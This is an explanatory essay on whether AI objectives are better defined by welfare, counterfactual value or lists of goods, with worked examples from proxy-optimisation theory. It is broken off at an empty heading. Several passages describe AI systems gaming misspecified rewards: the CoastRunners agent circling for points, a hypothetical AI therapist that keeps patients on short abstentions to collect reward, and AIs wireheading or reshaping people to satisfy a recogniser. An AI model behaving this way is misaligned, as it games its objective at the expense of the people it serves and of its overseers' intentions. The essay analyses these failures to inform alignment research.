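# Defining AI objectives by welfare or counterfactual value instead of a list of goods

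## What it means to define an objective by welfare or counterfactual value

An AI system's objective is the quantity that its developers build or train it to increase. Developers can define that quantity as a list of goods, such as health, income and knowledge, each measured separately. They can also define it by what those goods are for, which is how well people's lives go. Philosophers call this welfare or well-being. An objective can also be defined by counterfactual value, which depends on what would be true in a situation other than the actual one, such as how people would have fared without the system, what they would want if they knew more, or what they could achieve if they tried.

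Even in ordinary cases, an action can do well under one of these definitions and badly under another. For example, an assistant that talks people into taking night shifts raises their income but may well leave them worse off.

### Objective, reward, utility function and proxy

Much of modern AI relies on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. After it acts, the program receives a number called the reward, and it gradually settles on the way of behaving (its policy) that brings the most reward over time. The objective therefore enters training as the reward. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, stresses that such systems are very powerful optimisers, which is a safety problem if they optimise something nobody really wanted.

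In economics and decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that a person prefers. When the outcome is uncertain, the expected utility is the sum of each possible outcome's number multiplied by its probability. For example, an even chance of outcomes worth 4 and 10 has an expected utility of 7. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) recount the theorem behind this practice, in which von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that a utility function can represent any preference ordering that obeys certain axioms of rationality. A utility function in this sense represents what a person prefers, which may not be what is good for them.

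A proxy is a quantity that a system optimises in place of the one that matters. Gabriel gives the example of an agent that learned to maximise its score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. The agent went in circles collecting points and never finished the race. He adds that even when a proxy is almost right, maximising it can be disastrous by the standard of the true objective.

### Listed goods, preferences and interests as targets

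The developers of an assistant that advises people on work and money could score it on a fixed weighted sum of each user's income, savings and weeks in employment a year later. They could instead ask users to rate each reply and train the assistant towards high ratings, which would make the objective what people say they prefer. Or they could aim at how well the users' lives go, and treat income, savings and ratings only as evidence about that.

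Current practice relies mostly on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect people's judgements of a model's answers and train the model on them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain that this method assumes people choose roughly as a utility function would predict. In the most common version, the probability that a person picks option c is proportional to exp(β × expected utility of c). At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the choices approach perfect consistency. Developers infer the utilities from the choices, so if someone reliably picks the flattering answer, the model assigns flattery the higher utility. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) remark in *Positive Alignment* that the mechanism doesn't favour any value system, and that the preferences it picks up need not match any fuller idea of a flourishing life.

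Gabriel compares these targets with several that lie between them. An AI that follows instructions literally can fail as King Midas did when he got his wish that everything he touched turn to gold. Following the intention behind an instruction avoids this problem, but intentions can be misinformed or malicious. A system could instead follow revealed preferences, the economists' term for preferences inferred from behaviour. This is technically difficult because many different reward functions fit the same behaviour, and choosing among them requires contestable assumptions about human rationality. It also raises moral problems, because people choose things that harm them and have preferences about how others should live. They also scale down their wishes to fit poor circumstances, a point Gabriel takes from the economist Amartya Sen. Informed preferences, the ones a person would have if rational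 and well informed, remove mistakes of fact but not destructive aims, because someone with full information could still want anything.

Interests, or well-being, do better in this comparison. Gabriel argues that people disagree about the elements of a good life only within a fairly narrow range, and that an AI serving someone's interests would not assist in self-harm. But he also points out that theft may be in the thief's interest, and that punishing an innocent scapegoat may be in the interest of a whole society. An account of interests does not by itself settle how to trade one person's claims against another's, whether animals and future people count, or whether nature has value of its own. He proposes aligning AI with fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse, with well-being as one part of those principles. Anyone who proposes a pure welfare objective needs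 an answer to the scapegoat case, and a better measure of welfare would not provide one.

### What welfare consists in

The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) gives wealth as the standard example of an instrumental good, valuable only as a means, whereas well-being is what ultimately makes a life go well. The Gradient's *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing* applies this to economic growth, education and democracy, which on its account matter through their effect on people's lived experience. Philosophers have long disagreed about what well-being consists in, and most still sort the answers as Parfit did in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984).

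According to hedonism, welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. Friendship or a pay rise is good for a person exactly in so far as it makes that person's experience better. (Many people resist this because they would refuse a machine that fed them perfect illusions of success.)

According to desire theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* traces the current dominance of this view to welfare economics, where economists could observe choices but could not easily measure pleasure. Parfit challenges the simple version, which equates welfare with the sum of satisfied desires, by imagining an injection that leaves you with an extremely strong desire, every morning, for another dose. The drug gives no pleasure, and you will never run short of it. On the simple version, addicting you would make you better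 off. Parfit finds this implausible and prefers to count only a person's preferences about their life as a whole, or about some large part of it. A product that creates a craving and then satisfies it is like the drug in Parfit's example.

Objective list theories hold that certain things are good for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's examples include knowledge, developing one's abilities and being a good parent. He also lists bad things, such as being deceived, manipulated or deprived of liberty. Critics call such theories elitist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one reply, a hybrid theory on which the listed things benefit a person only when they also bring pleasure or satisfy a desire.

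Not everyone accepts Parfit's division of welfare theories. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being*, for example, argues for a more expansive one. Parfit's division is still useful enough for AI, because the theories imply different advice. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) apply it to assistants whose users may want things that are incompatible with their long-term health. They suspect that an assistant built on desire satisfaction would be easier to steer towards spurious goals than one built on an objective list, and they ask developers to disclose which conception of welfare they have assumed.

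Objective list theories are themselves theories of welfare, so the presence of a list doesn't distinguish listed goods from a welfare objective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even hedonism could be seen as a kind of list theory. A more useful distinction is between saying which things make a life good and saying why they are good for the person who lives it. Developers who give a machine a list of goods decide what counts when they write the list. They often include means such as income, and they leave out why the items are good, so the machine has no basis for dropping one that has stopped helping. A welfare definition supplies that criterion and leaves the machine to work out which goods meet it. For example, more money could let one user pay off a debt but require another to spend a further year in a job she hates.

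Any theory of welfare can be paired with either kind of objective. A hedonist could give the machine a fixed list of things known to please people. An objective list theorist could ask it to find out what friendship or knowledge amounts to in a particular life, and to keep the entries open to revision. A fixed list has the advantage that anyone can check it, while a machine that works out the goods for itself may get them wrong. But a theorem about incomplete objectives gives conditions under which leaving a good off the list does lasting damage.

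### Three forms of counterfactual value

Value relative to a baseline is the welfare that follows an action minus the welfare that would have followed a stated alternative, called the baseline. If a tutoring program coaches a student for an exam she would have passed just as comfortably without it, the result is good but the program contributed nothing to it.

Informed value is what people would want, or judge good, if they knew more and had reflected longer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an orphan who grows up training to be a monk. He can stay, or leave to become a cook or a gardener, and he stays because he has no conception of the other two lives. His actual preference is for the monastery, but he might prefer something else after a year in a kitchen or a garden.

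Attainable value is how well people could achieve various goals, whether or not they pursue them. When the only evening college in a town closes, a nurse who never meant to retrain feels no difference, but she has lost the option. The closest idea in the literature is Sen's theory of human development, which Gabriel summarises as the view that welfare stems from the ability to exercise certain core capabilities.

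The three can conflict. If software manages someone's finances for ten years, she may be better off each year than she would have been without it, but by the end she may be unable to manage them herself. Informed value depends on whether she would have accepted that trade-off with full knowledge of it.

A desire theorist has to compare the life a person lives with lives they could have lived, awkward as those comparisons are. Parfit imagines choosing between a party and an evening at home with *King Lear*, knowing he would be glad of either choice. If we counted only the preferences he ends up with, each evening would be better than the other, which is a contradiction. He therefore also counts the preferences he would have had on the other evening, and compares the strength of the two sets.

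### The objective as a formula

A single template covers most of the proposals:

J(π) = E[ Σᵢ wᵢ × ( Wᵢ(π) − Wᵢ(b) ) ]

Here π is the system's policy, b is the baseline, and i runs over the people who count. Wᵢ(π) is how well person i fares under the policy, Wᵢ(b) is how well they would have fared under the baseline, and wᵢ is their weight. The objective multiplies the difference between Wᵢ(π) and Wᵢ(b) by each person's weight and adds up the results. E denotes the average of this sum over the ways events might turn out, weighted by probability. W can represent informed value (what a better-informed person would judge good) or attainable value (what the person is able to achieve).

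If the baseline is the same whatever the system does, subtracting it changes every policy's score by the same amount and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The subtraction still sets the zero point, so a positive J means people are, on balance, better off than under the alternative.

| Part of the formula | Problem | Section |
|---|---|---|
| W replaced by a fixed sum of named goods | omitted goods | What goes wrong when an objective lists goods |
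| W as quality of experience | whether experience is all that counts | Experienced welfare as the quantity to be increased |
| i, w and the sum | who counts, and how much | Whose welfare counts and how it is added up |
| W(b) | choice of alternative | Value compared with what would have happened otherwise |
| W as informed judgement | which information, how much reflection | What people would value if they were better informed |
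| W as range of achievable goals | which goals to include | What people remain able to achieve |
| Observed value of W | error and bias | Measuring welfare |
| Predicted value of W | errors of a learned scorer | Reward models that predict welfare |
| J as a training signal for π | delay and noise | Training on later outcomes instead of immediate approval |
| Influence of π on the measurement of W, or on person i | manipulation | When the system can change the measurement or the person |

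The template assumes that W is a single number, which not everyone accepts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, T. M. Scanlon thought that no theory would ever explain how the elements of a good life compare, because so much depends on context. The encyclopedia responds that people make such comparisons all the time, for instance when deciding whether to take a well-paid job far from friends and family. That seems true of many decisions, but it hardly shows that one scale fits them all. Laukkonen and colleagues worry that a system that treats well-being as one quantity to maximise may become paternalistic, and they want people to keep the authority to decide what flourishing means for them.

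An invented case, with invented numbers, shows the arithmetic. A user asks an assistant about leaving a job. Reply A reassures the user, who at once rates it 8 out of 10. Reply B challenges the user's reasoning and gets a 6. Four weeks later the user's welfare, also on a ten-point scale, is 5.8 after reply A or 6.4 after reply B. Without the assistant it would have been 6.0. With one person and a weight of 1, the formula gives:

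- reply A: 5.8 − 6.0 = −0.2
- reply B: 6.4 − 6.0 = +0.4

Training on approval favours A, while training on the welfare difference favours B. But only the rating is available immediately, and no developer will ever see all three welfare figures for the same user, because the user lives through only one of the three scenarios.

Gabriel and colleagues hold that assistants should not harm their users' well-being, but take no position on whether assistants should aim to improve it. If harm means leaving users worse off than they would have been without an assistant, reply A fails even that standard. A developer who saw the rating of 8 and the later 5.8 could not detect this harm without the estimate of 6.0.

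## What goes wrong when an objective lists goods

Developers who cannot observe how well a user's life is going can still count the user's income, savings and weeks in employment. Any such list will leave something out, though sometimes this is harmless. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) built a mathematical model to find out when such omissions cause harm.

### A model of omitted goods

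In the model, the state of the world is a row of numbers, one for each feature that people care about. True utility rises with each feature. Increasing any feature uses finite resources, so only some combinations are feasible. Each feature also has a lower bound. The designers cannot write down true utility in full, so they give the AI a proxy that depends on only some of the features, and the AI keeps changing the state of the world to raise the proxy.

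Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply this to a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. Users' attention is limited, which the paper models by capping the sum of the squares of the four values at 100. Ad revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. As the system optimizes the proxy, true utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. True utility is highest, at 20, when all four values are 5. If no value can go below zero, the proxy is highest when revenue and engagement quality are about 7.07 each and the other two are zero, which gives a true utility of about 14.1.

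The zeros follow from a theorem that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every feature missing from the proxy is at its lower bound there. If the AI settled on a state in which diversity was still above its minimum, cutting diversity slightly would leave the proxy unchanged and free resources that the AI could spend on revenue. That spending would raise the proxy, so the original state did not maximise it. This happens even if the AI has no hostility towards diversity, and the same reasoning applies to any other omitted feature.

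The proof assumes that every feature uses up resources, but in practice some goods help to produce others. If people who sleep well earn more, protecting their sleep helps a system maximise earnings, at least until more sleep would reduce them. The theorem is most worrying for goods that compete with the listed ones for time, money or attention, as friendship often competes with work.

### Two goods on one budget

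*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives a smaller example with two features, x and y, which could be happiness and beauty. True utility is x + y. Neither feature can fall below zero, and the budget is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, so each further unit of a feature uses twice as much of the budget as the one before. The best state splits the budget evenly, with x and y both at about 3.32 and a total utility of about 6.64.

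Now suppose beauty is hard to measure, and the designers use x alone as the proxy. The AI ends at x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. The table shows one route it could take from (3, 3). The last column gives how much y the AI must give up, at each point, for each further unit of x.

| x | y | True utility | y lost per unit of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 | 9 |
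| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 | 19 |

At first the AI uses idle resources, and everyone gains. Once these run out, it can increase the listed goods only by taking from y, a good the objective omits, and each additional unit takes more of y than the last. The AI's score on the proxy objective rises throughout. Experiments with learned reward models have produced a similar pattern.

If the AI starts at (2, 2), it ends in the same corner, but true utility rises from 4 to 4.25. If it holds y at 2 for as long as it can, it passes through (4, 2), where true utility is 6. Anyone who compared only the start and the end would see a gain of 0.25 and miss that the AI had reached a gain of 2 and then lost most of it.

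### When an omission makes things worse than before

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a condition for serious harm, and Neth calls this condition Compactness. Roughly, it holds if pushing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every level of utility, the states that reach that level and respect the budget must form a closed and bounded set. If this condition holds and some omitted feature can fall far enough, optimising an incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility below any given level. In Neth's example, if y could fall to −10, the AI would lower it that far, which would raise x from 4.25 to 4.32 and reduce true utility to about −5.68.

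Neth thinks the Compactness condition is too weak in one respect and too strong in another. It is too weak because the harm depends on lower bounds being low, which the condition does not guarantee. His example satisfies Compactness, yet the AI that starts from (2, 2) ends in a better state than it started in, because y cannot go below zero. The condition is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get. Neth applies an S-shaped function to x + y that always gives a value between 0 and 1. The ranking of states stays the same, and the AI ends in the same bad state, but Compactness no longer holds.

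He proposes two replacements. One, Minimal Balance, holds if at least one omitted feature is above its minimum in every feasible state where true utility is highest. Together with the theorem, it implies that the state that maximizes the proxy is never the best state. This conclusion is modest, because a state can fall short of the best possible one and still be much better than the present.

Actual Balance holds if some omitted feature is now above its minimum and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present state. Fully optimising the proxy must then leave things worse than doing nothing. The condition correctly distinguishes Neth's two starting points. At (3, 3), utility is 6 and the most any state without y can reach is 4.25, so Actual Balance holds. It fails at (2, 2) because utility there is only 4, which is below that maximum. The condition requires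 only a ranking of states from better to worse, with no units of utility, which makes it easier to accept for something as hard to quantify as welfare.

Deciding whether Actual Balance holds for a real list requires a judgement about the goods left off it. For example, if a world without friendship would be worse than ours however healthy, rich and knowledgeable its inhabitants were, then fully maximising a list of only health, income and knowledge would be a mistake. Most people would probably agree about friendship and disagree about, say, traditional crafts. Neth also stresses that his results concern the long run. They don't establish how quickly a system would approach the corner, and a system with little control over the world may never get near it.

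### Wrong weights, and means treated as ends

An objective that lists every good can still fail if it trades them off at the wrong rates. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) describe a restaurant agent that values both meals served and customer satisfaction, and has accurate data on both. Depending on how it trades one against the other, its best plan may be to serve as many meals as possible and abandon satisfaction entirely. More generally, they show that any state in which no good can rise without another falling is the top choice of some objective that counts all the goods.

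In Neth's example, a proxy of 2x + y overweights x by a factor of two, and the AI stops at about (3.74, 2.74), where true utility is 6.47, a loss of less than 3 per cent. With a proxy of 19x + y, it ends at (4.25, 0), the same point it would reach if the designers had left out y. On this budget, moderate errors in the weights do much less damage than an omission. They would do more damage on a budget that penalized extremes less.

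When a list includes means, such as income, training on it rewards the AI for them as if they were ends. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) imagines an AI therapist for patients with obsessive compulsive disorder. In the usual treatment, patients resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute at first, then for longer periods. If the training reward includes credit for each short abstention, the AI can collect that credit indefinitely by never moving patients on to longer ones, whereas the credit would stop if a patient were cured and left.

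In the mathematical version, a common state is worth 0, a stepping stone −1 and a goal M. At each step, a system that tries to leave the common state reaches the stepping stone with a small probability ε. From there it can go on to the goal, after which it returns to the common state. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the designers credit the stepping stone with 5, a twentieth of the goal's value. Under this proxy, staying on the stepping stone earns 5 per step, while completing rounds earns only about 1.03. The system therefore stays on the stepping stone, where its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible average.

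Rewards learned from people's choices can also treat means as ends, even if designers don't write that mistake in by hand. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may enjoy them or may only want to be healthy, and common methods of learning rewards from choices do not separate the two. Still, rewarding means can be useful because frequent rewards help a system learn faster. Marklund and colleagues cite a classic method for adding such rewards without changing which policies are preferred.

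### Revising the list, or stopping in time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell conclude that designers should keep revising the objective. They define a feature's sensitivity as the gain in true utility per unit of resources used when the feature rises slightly. At (4, 2) in Neth's example, y is four times as sensitive as x, so the designers should replace x with y in the proxy. A proxy made of the most sensitive features raises true utility for a while, as long as the AI wastes nothing. If the AI might destroy a great deal of an omitted good for a tiny gain in a listed one, the only safe instruction is for it to switch off at once. They also describe a procedure that reaches the best state. At each stage, the proxy contains only the most and the least sensitive feature, and the AI holds all the others constant.

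Neth replies that designers would need to measure every feature and its effect on true utility to know which features to include. Designers who could do that would hardly need a proxy. The AI would also have to hold constant some features that nobody can measure.

He has more hope for a cruder policy of optimising the best available proxy until things start getting worse, then stopping to look for a better one. The designers need to know only whether true utility is rising or falling. On the route in the table, they would stop at 6.58, close to the maximum of 6.64. On a route that starts from (2, 2) and holds y at 2 for as long as possible, they would stop at 6. Real cases are harder because the damage may appear late or have an unrelated cause, such as a natural disaster. The AI must also let people switch it off. Cross and colleagues suggest building systems that optimise less hard to begin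 with, such as quantilisers, which select an action from the top fraction of those available instead of always taking the best.

Developers who train a system on a list of goods still have a reason to measure welfare, because they need some estimate of how people are faring to know when to stop. They could use the estimate only as a warning and keep it out of the training signal, where the system would learn to exploit errors in the estimate.

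### What a welfare objective changes

If the objective is how well the patient's life goes, a one-minute abstention counts only for its effect on the patient, and nobody has to list the useful steps in advance. A welfare definition also changes what belongs in true utility. In the recommender example, ad revenue counts as good in itself, just as community well-being does. Under a welfare definition, revenue would count only to the extent that it improved someone's life.

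A welfare objective can still leave out something valuable. Neth suggests happiness as x and beauty as y, so the incomplete proxy in his example is itself a simple welfare objective. Whether the final state is a failure depends on the theory of value. A hedonist would say that (4.25, 0) is the best state, because true utility is x alone and beauty matters only through the pleasure people take in it. An objective list theorist who thinks beauty makes a life better would say that the designers measured welfare badly. Someone who thinks beauty has value apart from anyone's life would object even to a perfect measure of welfare.

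A welfare function that is nearly right can also fail. Cross and colleagues consider value functions that vary smoothly over a bounded world. They prove that for any such function, and any margin of error above zero, another function stays within that margin almost everywhere but is highest at the worst possible state. They construct it by adding a thin spike at that state. They admit that the construction is not very natural, and that the proof leaves open how often training would produce anything like it.

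*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) extends the worry to nearly any fixed objective that scores outcomes, including a fixed welfare objective. Under the paper's conditions, a sufficiently capable system will cause a catastrophe unless its designers supply a prohibitive amount of information about what they want. Random or simple behaviour is safe under the same conditions, because causing great damage requires competence, and a system with the right limits on its capability does valuable work. The paper also notes that most known cases of systems exploiting flawed objectives have been benign. Replacing a list with welfare may improve the target, but it does not make unlimited optimisation safe.

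### The argument that value is complex

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of advanced AI since the 2000s, doubts that any short specification would be adequate. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he claims that a future will contain almost nothing of worth without "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". His argument depends on how much information human values contain and what happens if some of it is lost.

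The first claim uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given thing. According to *Complexity of value*, the preferences of an AI that acted well without further input from people would have to contain a large amount of data. A separate LessWrong entry, also titled *Complexity of value*, explains fragility with the example of a telephone number. Dialling nine of the ten digits correctly does not connect you to someone 90 per cent similar to your friend. An AI given every human value except novelty might fill the future with people repeating one optimal experience for ever. In *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky calls attempting a short list of values a fool's errand, then names sympathy, boredom and consciousness.

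The fragility of value depends on how the goods combine. In Neth's example they add up, and leaving out y loses 36 per cent of the achievable total. If true utility were x multiplied by y, the best state would score about 11 and the corner, where y is zero, would score zero. Consciousness plausibly works like a multiplier, since happiness and friendship are worth little if nobody experiences them. Many other goods seem closer to additive, and a world that lost one of them would be poorer but not worthless. The telephone number analogy therefore fits goods that act as multipliers but is a poor fit for additive ones.

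Yudkowsky's argument applies to a short formula for welfare, such as total pleasure, as much as to a short list of goods. But it allows for what *Complexity of value* calls a "meta" solution, in which the AI's instructions tell it how to find out what people value. A welfare objective can take this form by directing the system to learn from people what makes their lives go well. The specification can then be short because it doesn't need to include those details.

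### The case for lists

Neth describes the choice of an objective as a dilemma. A broad utility function might capture everything that matters, but nobody can write it down. People can specify a narrow one, such as money, but maximising it eventually does harm. Someone who defends lists can accept both points and still prefer a list because people can write one.

A written list of goods is easier to audit than a welfare objective. An outside auditor with payroll and hospital records can check whether incomes and health rose as a developer claims. To check a claim about welfare, the auditor and the developer would first have to agree on what welfare is and how to infer it. A list is also easier to debate in public. People who think it neglects sleep or overvalues income can propose a new entry or a different weight without knowing anything about machine learning. And when the results are bad,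 it is easier to notice that an item is missing from a list than to find an error inside a neural network.

None of this prevents the failures in Neth's example. An auditor who checked the state (4.25, 0) against a list containing only x would report complete success. Adding indicators helps somewhat, and Neth allows that several may serve a government better than GDP alone. But a longer list can still omit what nobody knows how to measure.

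Named goods may be more useful as limits than as targets. Suppose the AI in Neth's example must keep beauty at 3 or above while it maximises happiness. It stops with happiness at 3.58 and beauty at 3, where true utility is 6.58. The designers don't have to decide how much beauty is worth relative to happiness, but they do have to think of beauty, measure it and choose a sensible floor. With a floor of 1, the AI would continue until happiness was 4.17 and beauty was 1, leaving people worse off than when it started. Lists of capabilities, which name what people should be able to do, could be used in the same way. A developer could set floors for the goods that people can name and check, and use an estimate of welfare to guide the remaining choices.

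## Experienced welfare as the quantity to be increased

Before a developer can use an estimate of welfare to guide a system's choices, someone has to define welfare. The oldest definition that produces a number is experienced welfare, which is how good or bad a person's experience is at each moment, summed over time. Jeremy Bentham proposed something close to it in 1789. According to Lander University's notes on his calculus, he valued a single pleasure or pain by its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time.

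### An area under a curve

In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a machine that would record the height of a person's pleasure as a continuous line. The person's happiness between two dates would be the area between that line and zero. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, turned this picture into a theory. They call the height of the line instant utility, written here as u(t), and they define the total over a period of length T as

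U = ∫₀ᵀ v(u(t)) dt

The function v converts levels of feeling into units that can be added. A higher level of feeling never gets a lower value, and a neutral experience gets the value 0.

The integral follows from three axioms. Adding a stretch of neutral experience to an episode leaves its total unchanged. Raising instant utility at any moment never lowers the total. Replacing part of an episode with one that has a higher total raises the total of the whole episode. Kahneman and colleagues prove that, given a technical continuity condition, a ranking of episodes obeys these axioms exactly when the integral reproduces it for some function v. The proof divides time into equal intervals. The replacement axiom makes each interval's contribution independent of the others, so the total is a sum with one term per interval. The neutral-time axiom implies that the same function gives every term,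 because a feeling counts the same whether a neutral stretch comes before or after it. As the intervals shrink, the sum becomes an integral.

It follows that the order of events doesn't matter, only how long a person spends at each level of feeling, and that adding pain can never improve an episode. People's choices conflict with this second point. In an experiment reported by Kahneman and colleagues, 32 people held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds in one trial. In another, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for a further 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15°C. When asked which trial to repeat, 69 per cent chose the longer one.

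Among the 21 people who felt their pain clearly ease, average pain on a 14-point scale was 8.5 after 60 seconds and 4.4 after 90. If the pain fell steadily, the extra half-minute added about 190 point-seconds of pain, yet 17 of the 21 preferred the longer trial. They seem to have judged each trial in memory by the average of its worst and last moments, ignoring how long it lasted. A system that inferred welfare from these choices would learn to extend painful experiences with a milder ending, even though this increases the total pain.

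### What has to be true for the sum to make sense

The integral needs a real zero point. Suppose a person rates a two-hour visit at a steady 6 out of 10 and a five-hour visit at a steady 4. If 0 on the scale is neutral, the visits total 12 and 20, and the longer one is better. If 5 is neutral, they total +2 and −5, and the shorter one is better. Kahneman and colleagues argue that the neutral point is real by comparing it with temperature. Someone who puts one hand in warm water and the other in warmer water eventually reports that neither hand feels hot or cold, so different temperatures can produce the same neutral feeling. This is an argument by analogy, and it is harder to judge whether a mood is neutral than whether a hand feels warm.

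Intensities must also be comparable. A minute of joy outweighs an hour of headache only if the joy is more than 60 times as intense as the pain, and few people could say whether the true ratio is nearer 40 or 80. Some evidence suggests that people share a common scale. The reported pleasure of sugar solutions and the reported pain of electric shocks vary with the stimulus in an orderly way, and the pattern is similar from person to person. In a Toronto hospital, patients' overall ratings of discomfort during a colonoscopy correlated at 0.67 with their physicians' ratings. Daniel Read, in *Back to Kahneman* (2024), asks whether a pain scale could have captured everything those patients felt, which may have included fear, hope and curiosity.

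Finally, each moment must have a value that doesn't depend on the moments before and after it. Kahneman and colleagues agree that activities interact, so that a hard walk is less appealing after a morning of tennis than after a morning at a computer. But they score feelings, and u(t) already includes the tired walker's lower enjoyment. The remaining difficulty is deciding where an episode ends. In Read's example, a party gives pleasure from the day the invitation arrives and goes on affecting the guest through memory. Read cannot think of any episode that could be added to a life without changing the rest of it. This objection doesn't apply to the integral over a whole life, but it is a strong argument against scoring an AI system on how pleasant one conversation was.

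Kahneman and colleagues limit their theory to situations where someone has already made a separate value judgement that experience is the relevant standard. They don't claim that pleasure and pain are all that matters. A developer who makes U a system's entire objective has judged experience to be the relevant standard in every situation the system will meet.

### Bentham's arithmetic in software

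In the mid-2000s, Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen wrote Jeremy, a program named after Bentham that recommended the action with the highest expected net pleasure. According to CogSci Summaries, it scored each action by multiplying the intensity, duration and probability of each affected person's pleasure, then adding the results, with displeasure counted as negative. For example, an 80 per cent chance of two hours at intensity 3 scores 4.8 and beats a guaranteed hour at intensity 4, which scores 4. When intensity is constant, intensity times duration equals the integral of pleasure over time, and multiplying by probability gives its expected value.

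Jeremy took all its estimates from its users. The Andersons later built a medical adviser that weighed several duties. One reason to look beyond Bentham, according to Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, is that no theory of right action based on a single principle is generally accepted.

*Expected Utilitarianism* (2020) claims that reinforcement learning implicitly includes a crude form of hedonistic utilitarianism. The two are only partly alike. A reinforcement learner maximises a sum of momentary rewards, but the sum is hedonistic only if the designers tie the reward to someone's pleasure. Designers also usually discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one, whereas the integral gives both the same weight. Kahneman and colleagues defend equal weighting because discounting favours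 actions with immediate benefits and long-term costs, including many self-destructive habits.

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001) that relatively simple machines should first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Developers would then hard-wire the result as the reward for more intelligent machines, which would also learn to predict people's future happiness. He warned against using average happiness as the measure, since a machine could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people. His model was the love of a mother, who values each child and puts effort where it is needed.

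### The dispute about smiles

In a 2003 mailing-list message that Hibbard quoted in his answer, Yudkowsky objected that a euphoria drug would satisfy such a recogniser, as would quintillions of tiny mannequins. He later replaced the mannequins with a galaxy tiled with molecular smiley faces. *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006) called this contradictory because it assumes an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a smiley face from a human face.

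Yudkowsky replied by email that June that Hibbard was measuring stupidity by distance from what the programmers wanted. There is no separate AI that inspects the code and rejects it if it does the wrong thing, because the AI is the code. *Magical Categories* explains how the error could arise. In its example, the training pictures are smiles, labelled positive, and frowns, cats, a boat and a car, labelled negative. One rule that fits every label excludes molecular smiley faces, and another includes them. The pictures don't determine which rule the machine learns. While the machine is weak, it never makes a molecular smiley face, so nobody has a reason to label one.

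Whether Hibbard or Yudkowsky is right depends on when the recogniser learns. In the 2001 design, simple machines learn to recognise happiness and developers then freeze the result, so a brilliant planner could be paired with a crude recogniser. The planner could distinguish a mannequin from a person and still be rewarded for the mannequin. If the recogniser is as capable as Hibbard assumed in 2006, he is right that it won't mistake smiley faces for happy people. Hibbard also pointed out that, under his 2004 revision, the recogniser would keep learning from people's agreement. Yudkowsky answered that the machine would then mass-produce things that resembled people agreeing.

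Yudkowsky added that even a perfect detector of human smiles would not be enough, because the machine could wire people's faces into permanent smiles. Robin Lee Powell, another member of the mailing list, described the problem without smiles, saying that the machine would find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard replied that his target was long-term life satisfaction. He said that people recognise it in those who are active, have love in their lives and do meaningful work, and that the machine would recognise it too.

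Six years later, in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) withdrew the idea, accepting that the AI would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy. He still thought the smiley-face argument was mistaken, but he had conceded a point close to Powell's. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) has the system judge possible futures by people's current values, which removes the reward for altering those values.

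### Switched-on pleasure

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such outcomes perverse instantiation, meaning that a system achieves a goal as written but in a way that the people who wrote it would reject. In his example, a system given the goal "make us happy" implants electrodes in people's pleasure centres. A laboratory precedent is a 1954 experiment, recalled by Hibbard, in which a rat pressed a bar to send current into the reward centre of its own brain.

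If an AI wired people's faces into smiles, its measure of welfare would be wrong, because those people might be miserable. If it used electrodes to produce real bliss, the measure would be correct, and anyone who still objected would have to object to hedonism itself. But a rat that keeps pressing a bar for current shows only that it wants the current, not that it enjoys it. If the electrodes produced craving without pleasure, like the drug in Parfit's example, the measure would again be wrong, because it would track wanting instead of enjoyment. Unlimited optimisation makes either use of electrodes more likely. For a system with modest powers, improving someone's sleep would usually be easier than operating on their brain.

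Hedonists can reply that much of the horror at this case comes from thinking of real drugs, which wear off, damage health and hurt families. The integral already includes those harms. If the bliss lasted and harmed nobody, a consistent hedonist would accept that it was good for the person, but it would not follow that a machine may impose it. Kahneman and colleagues reject the usual assumption that people know what is good for them, but they still see strong reasons to leave people alone, because freedom is valuable and coercive power could be abused.

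### The experience machine

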